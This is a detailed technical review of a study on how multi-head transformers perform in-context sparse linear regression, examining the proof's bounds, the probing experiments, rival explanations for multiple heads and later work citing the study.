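The smaller term is probably correct, though, because one step of the proof is looser than necessary. That step bounds the chance weights using the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which adds a factor of $s$. Treating $x_j y$ as a product of two Gaussian variables, with variances $1$ and $1 + \sigma^2$, bounds the squared chance weights by about $(1+\sigma^2)/n$ instead of $s/n$. For moderate noise, the rest of the argument then gives $ds/n^2$.

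The lower bounds have another gap. For ridge with $n > d$, the appendix proves only a bound of $\sigma^2 d/\big((1+\lambda)^2 n\big)$, and its bound for gradient descent has similar factors in $\eta$ and $\eta t$. The theorem omits these factors, but they matter because they shrink the proven bounds towards zero when the penalty is very strong or the run very short. In those cases the methods barely learn anything and have a large bias, which the proof discards.

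This gap also looks repairable. OLS, ridge and plain gradient descent all rescale the least-squares solution along directions that depend only on the inputs. The random coefficients have an average square of $1/d$ in every direction, so even the best rescaling leaves an average error of about $\sigma^2 d/(n + \sigma^2 d)$ when $n$ is well above $d$. This error is at least half of $\sigma^2 d/n$ whenever $n$ exceeds $\sigma^2 d$, so the theorem's comparison still holds.

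The logarithms are a more serious limitation. With $n = 10^7$, $d = 1{,}000$, $s = 5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the rate $s/n + ds^2/n^2$ is about 200 times smaller than $d/n$, but the logarithmic factors multiply it by about 31,000. If the hidden constants are 1, the guarantee for preprocess-then-optimize is about 0.015, roughly 150 times higher than the lower bound for the other methods. With $s = 5$, the guarantee would fall below that lower bound only somewhere above half a million features. The theorem therefore describes how the errors grow and proves no advantage at sizes like these. The algorithm may still do far better in practice than its guarantee.

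The condition on $n$ is also hard to meet. When there are more features than examples, $d$ is larger than $n$, so the condition requires $d$ to exceed $t^6 s^9$ too. With a constant of 1, five relevant features and five steps, there must be more than 30 billion features.

### A direct simulation

Since the guarantee is so loose, it helps that Chen and colleagues also ran the algorithm without a transformer. They compared gradient descent on the original features with gradient descent on the reweighted ones, at the same five noise levels as the main experiments. Both versions started from zero and ran for thousands of steps. For each version, they tried seven step sizes, from 1 to $10^{-6}$ in factors of ten, and kept the one with the lowest average excess risk.

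The reweighted version converged better and reached a lower excess risk. If reweighting lets the solution leave the span of the inputs, one would expect a lower final error as well as faster progress. But the error was still considerable. The scales of the plots suggest that the lowest excess risk was around 1 with little noise and around 2 at $\sigma = 0.8$, compared with 4 for always predicting zero.

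Chen and colleagues say the simulation is consistent with their algorithm's theoretical advantage over ridge and OLS, but they compared it only with plain gradient descent. A tuned ridge regression would have been a harder test at high noise, where its penalty helps most, and a comparison with Lasso would have shown how much of the benefit of sparsity the reweighting captures.

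## Whether trained transformers run the proposed algorithm

Reweighting clearly helps gradient descent in the simulation, but trained transformers could be solving the task in some other way. Chen and colleagues therefore examined the first layer's outputs in trained models. They ran no comparable test on the later layers, relying instead on earlier work linking attention to gradient descent, much of which concerns linear attention and non-sparse tasks.

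### The preprocessing probe

If the first layer reweights the features, its outputs should be easy to learn from. The preprocessing probe, or P-probing, tests this in three steps:

1. Give a trained model a prompt with 117 context examples and 11 queries, and record the first layer's output at each query, a vector of 256 numbers.
2. Treat these vectors as the inputs of a new regression problem. Run gradient descent from zero on ten of them, using their true labels, which the transformer never received.
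3. Predict the eleventh label with the fitted coefficients, and average the excess risk over 1,024 prompts.

Chen and colleagues compared models with one, four and eight heads at all five noise levels, tuning the step size for each model as in the simulation. Over about 90 steps of gradient descent, the risk fell faster and further with four or eight heads than with one. The plotted risks lie between about 2 and 4, so even the best models removed only about half of the avoidable error.

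This is good evidence that extra heads make the first layer's outputs more useful. It is much weaker evidence of reweighting, because the probe compares the models only with each other, not with the raw inputs. Without noise, gradient descent on ten raw inputs converges to an average excess risk of 1.5, and 90 steps of size 0.1 would bring it within about 0.1 of that. So the first layer's outputs seem harder to learn from than the raw inputs, even with eight heads.

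That doesn't mean the first layer lost information, because the residual connection carries the original features forward. But those features share the 256 numbers with everything else the layer computes, and ten examples are too few to identify which numbers matter. The probe may therefore understate what the layer has done. Running the probe on the raw inputs, and on inputs reweighted exactly by the algorithm, would have made the curves much easier to interpret.

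Context length is another complication, because training prompts had only 12 context examples and 4 queries. Chen and colleagues explain that they used many more examples than queries in the probe so that the model could handle 11 queries. This makes sense, since with 12 examples and 11 queries nearly half the columns would have no label, compared with a quarter in training and 9 per cent in the probe.

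But 117 examples also make it much easier for the first layer to separate relevant from irrelevant features. Without noise, the correlation weight of an irrelevant feature has a standard deviation of about 0.18 with 117 examples, compared to 0.58 with 12. The layer may well work on the longer prompt, because He and colleagues found that one-layer softmax models adapt to prompts longer than those in training, whereas linear attention needs explicit rescaling. Even so, the probe can't show how well the first layer separates these features at the prompt length it was trained on.

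### A rough prediction would also pass the probe

If the first layer added a rough prediction of the label to each query's vector instead of reweighting anything, gradient descent could do well by finding and scaling that prediction. If extra heads made the prediction more accurate, the multi-head models would have the lower curves, as they do.

A first layer could easily produce such a prediction. One step of plain gradient descent predicts $\sum_j \hat r_j x_j$, and with 117 noise-free examples and the best scaling, its excess risk would be about 0.5. The risks in the probe are far higher, so even a badly distorted version of this prediction could account for them.

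The two possibilities are also hard to distinguish, because the one-step prediction is the sum of the reweighted features, so a first layer that computed all 16 products $\hat r_j x_j$ would also have the prediction available. Distinguishing them requires checking whether the products are available separately, since the later layers need them in that form to run gradient descent on reweighted data.

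One could test whether a trained first layer reweights every feature by fitting a linear readout of each product $\hat r_j x_j$ from the layer's outputs on many prompts. The readout would explain nearly all of each product's variance if the layer reweighted every feature, but only about one sixteenth if it held just the sum of the products. A readout from the raw inputs would explain none of the variance, because each $\hat r_j$ is negative as often as it is positive. Chen and colleagues report no such readout, so there is no direct evidence that any trained model computes these products.

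### The construction and the trained models

The transformer in the proof is also quite different from the trained ones. It has 16 first-layer heads, linear attention and no MLPs, while the trained models had at most eight heads, softmax attention and MLPs. Eight linear heads can't reweight 16 features exactly, so a trained model that runs the algorithm must approximate it or implement it differently.

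Softmax and an MLP do offer a different way, and it needs very few heads. Suppose a head gives context example $i$ the score $c\,y_i$, whatever the receiving position, with $c$ small. (This requires a bias term, which Chen and colleagues leave out of their formula for simplicity.) Ignoring the queries, softmax turns the scores into weights of about $\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + c(y_i - \bar y)\right)$, so the head's weighted average of the inputs is approximately

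$$\bar x + c\,(\hat r - \bar y\,\bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average input and label, and $\hat r$ is the vector of all 16 correlation weights. A second head with the score $-c\,y_i$ gives the same expression with the sign of $c$ reversed. Subtracting one from the other removes the stray $\bar x$, and the MLP can then approximate the products $\hat r_j x_j$.

Two softmax heads could therefore do roughly what takes 16 linear ones. This solution is also built by hand, and there is no evidence that training finds it, but it weakens the argument from the number of heads. The proof makes it seem natural for reweighting to occupy every head in the first layer, but that depends on the simplified architecture.

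The main theorem doesn't apply at the size of the experiments either. It requires $n$ to be at least of order $t^2 s^3 d^{2/3}$ for $t$ gradient steps. With $s = 4$ and $d = 16$, that is about $406\,t^2$ examples, ignoring the unknown constant. After preprocessing, a three-layer model has enough layers left for two steps and a six-layer model for five, so the theorem requires roughly 1,600 to 10,000 examples, whereas the models trained on 12.

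With so few examples, some irrelevant features get large correlation weights by chance. In a noise-free prompt, the largest of the twelve irrelevant weights is typically about 1.1 in absolute value, while half of the relevant coefficients are smaller than 0.67. So in many prompts the algorithm would amplify some irrelevant feature more than most of the relevant ones.

A small number of layers is a problem too, because reweighting slows the learning of weak features even when examples are plentiful. With unlimited noise-free examples, the two steps available to a three-layer model would leave an average excess risk of

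$$4\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^2 (1-\eta_1 w^2)^2 (1-\eta_2 w^2)^2\right], \qquad w \sim N(0,1).$$

Here $w$ is a relevant coefficient. The best step sizes, $\eta_1$ of about 0.31 and $\eta_2$ of about 0.09, give a risk of 0.91. Five steps, in a six-layer model, would give a risk of 0.34.

These figures, like the others in this comparison, are calculated from the algorithm, not measured by Chen and colleagues. Based on these figures, a three-layer transformer with an error much lower than 0.9 on long prompts would probably be doing something other than two steps of gradient descent on reweighted features. A more general test would be to run the algorithm for as many steps as the model has room for and compare its predictions with the model's on each prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues made this kind of comparison for plain gradient descent, but Chen and colleagues report none for their algorithm.

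### Extra heads as a correction for softmax

There are other reasons why a transformer might benefit from several heads. In the one-layer softmax models of He and colleagues, the positive heads favour examples similar to the query and the negative heads favour dissimilar ones. Suppose a head scores example $i$ by $c\,\langle x_i, x_q\rangle$ and averages the labels. When $c$ is small, its output is approximately

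$$\bar y + \frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\langle x_i - \bar x,\; x_q\rangle.$$

The second term is a gradient step on centred inputs, and $\bar y$ is an unwanted offset. Subtracting a head with the opposite sign cancels the offset. In the trained multi-head models, the scores became very small, which is where this approximation works best. A single head cannot cancel the offset, and He and colleagues found that it learns a different method with larger scores, predicting from a weighted average of the labels of similar examples.

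He and colleagues report that the heads' scores have nearly the same scale and that their output weights sum to roughly zero. If the first layer of a deeper model had the same structure, removing any one head would upset the balance, and every head would look important even if the layer did no feature selection. This is a rival explanation for the even ablation shares in the first layer.

*Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression* (Cui, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of their 2025 paper, proves that a second head helps in a similar setting. It analyses one layer of softmax attention on a non-sparse, noise-free task with many examples. With $n$ examples, the error falls in proportion to $1/n$ for one head or two, but the constant is smaller for two because a single softmax head can't give an example negative weight. For five features and 1,000 examples,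 the paper's formulas give an error of about 0.019 for the best single head and about 0.008 for a well-chosen pair.

If extra heads helped in sparse regression only by correcting for softmax, they should also have helped in the non-sparse control experiment, but they made no clear difference there. This result counts against that explanation, although deeper models may have other ways to compensate for softmax.

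I wouldn't put too much weight on the control, though.

With 12 examples and 16 nonzero coefficients, no method can get the average excess risk below 4, and an error that large could hide a modest benefit from extra heads. The same benefit would be easier to see in the sparse task, where the achievable error is much lower. Neither rival account explains why the error kept falling beyond two heads in the four-layer sparse example, since He and colleagues found no further gain after the second head.

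### A different algorithm for sparse problems

Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm designed for sparsity. Their hand-built transformer has four attention heads in every layer. The heads carry out a gradient step multiplied by a matrix, and the MLP applies soft thresholding. Training chooses the matrix and the threshold for each layer, which makes this a learned version of the classical method for Lasso. The bound on the error falls exponentially with depth.

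The guarantee has much the same weakness as the one from Chen and colleagues. For three nonzero coefficients out of 20 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, it requires about 5,700 examples divided by an unspecified constant, while the experiments used 10.

In these three rival studies, only Liu and colleagues trained multi-layer models. He and colleagues trained single layers, and Cui and colleagues derived the best weights for a single layer and checked their formulas by simulation. Liu and colleagues' two models were 12-layer transformers, a small one with four heads per layer and a larger one, based on GPT-2, with eight. On noise-free prompts with 10 examples, the larger model had the lowest error, followed by the small one, then the learned algorithm run for 12 iterations, and then the classical methods.

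That ranking shows that trained transformers are very good at sparse regression, but not that they run the learned algorithm. Both models did better than the algorithm, so they presumably did something at least slightly different. Liu and colleagues compare only prediction errors and don't examine individual heads or layers.

The construction's four heads per layer don't contradict the finding that one head dominates each later layer, because the number of heads doesn't carry over to softmax models. The construction uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero. Its heads come in pairs labelled plus and minus, presumably so that each pair can represent both positive and negative scores.

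The thresholding matters more for interpreting the experiments, because it takes place in the MLPs and Chen and colleagues removed only attention heads. A later layer could have the same dominant head whether it ran plain gradient descent or followed its gradient step with soft thresholding, so the ablation and pruning results can't show which it does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis neglects the MLPs. The later layers might also use a faster method than gradient descent. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Fu and colleagues (2023) in which transformers seemed to learn something close to Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its gradient.

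### Replication and later use

No independent group appears to have repeated the head-by-head experiments, but this is based on a search that covered only arXiv and was not exhaustive. He et al. and Liu et al. cite the study as related work but did not rerun it.

*First Attentions Last* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models, cites the sparse regression study as one of three earlier studies showing that the first attention layer is especially important. This claim goes slightly beyond what the ablation shares support, because they compare heads only within a layer. The comparison between pruned and one-head models supports the claim better.

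Kim and colleagues also ran their own tests on GPT-2, using four collections of text. They removed the attention from one layer at a time and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Removing the first layer's attention raised perplexity far more than removing any later layer's. The model's predictions were also most sensitive to small changes in the first layer's attention output.

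They then designed a transformer that feeds the first layer's attention output directly into the MLPs of all later layers. In a model with 774 million parameters, this cut training time on four GPUs from 13.2 days to 8.6 and slightly improved perplexity, from 17.75 to 17.55. Later layers can evidently benefit from what the first one computes, which broadly fits the idea of preprocessing. But these tests remove or redirect a whole layer's attention, so they don't show whether a language model spreads the work evenly across the heads of its first layer, or whether it relies on one head in each later layer.
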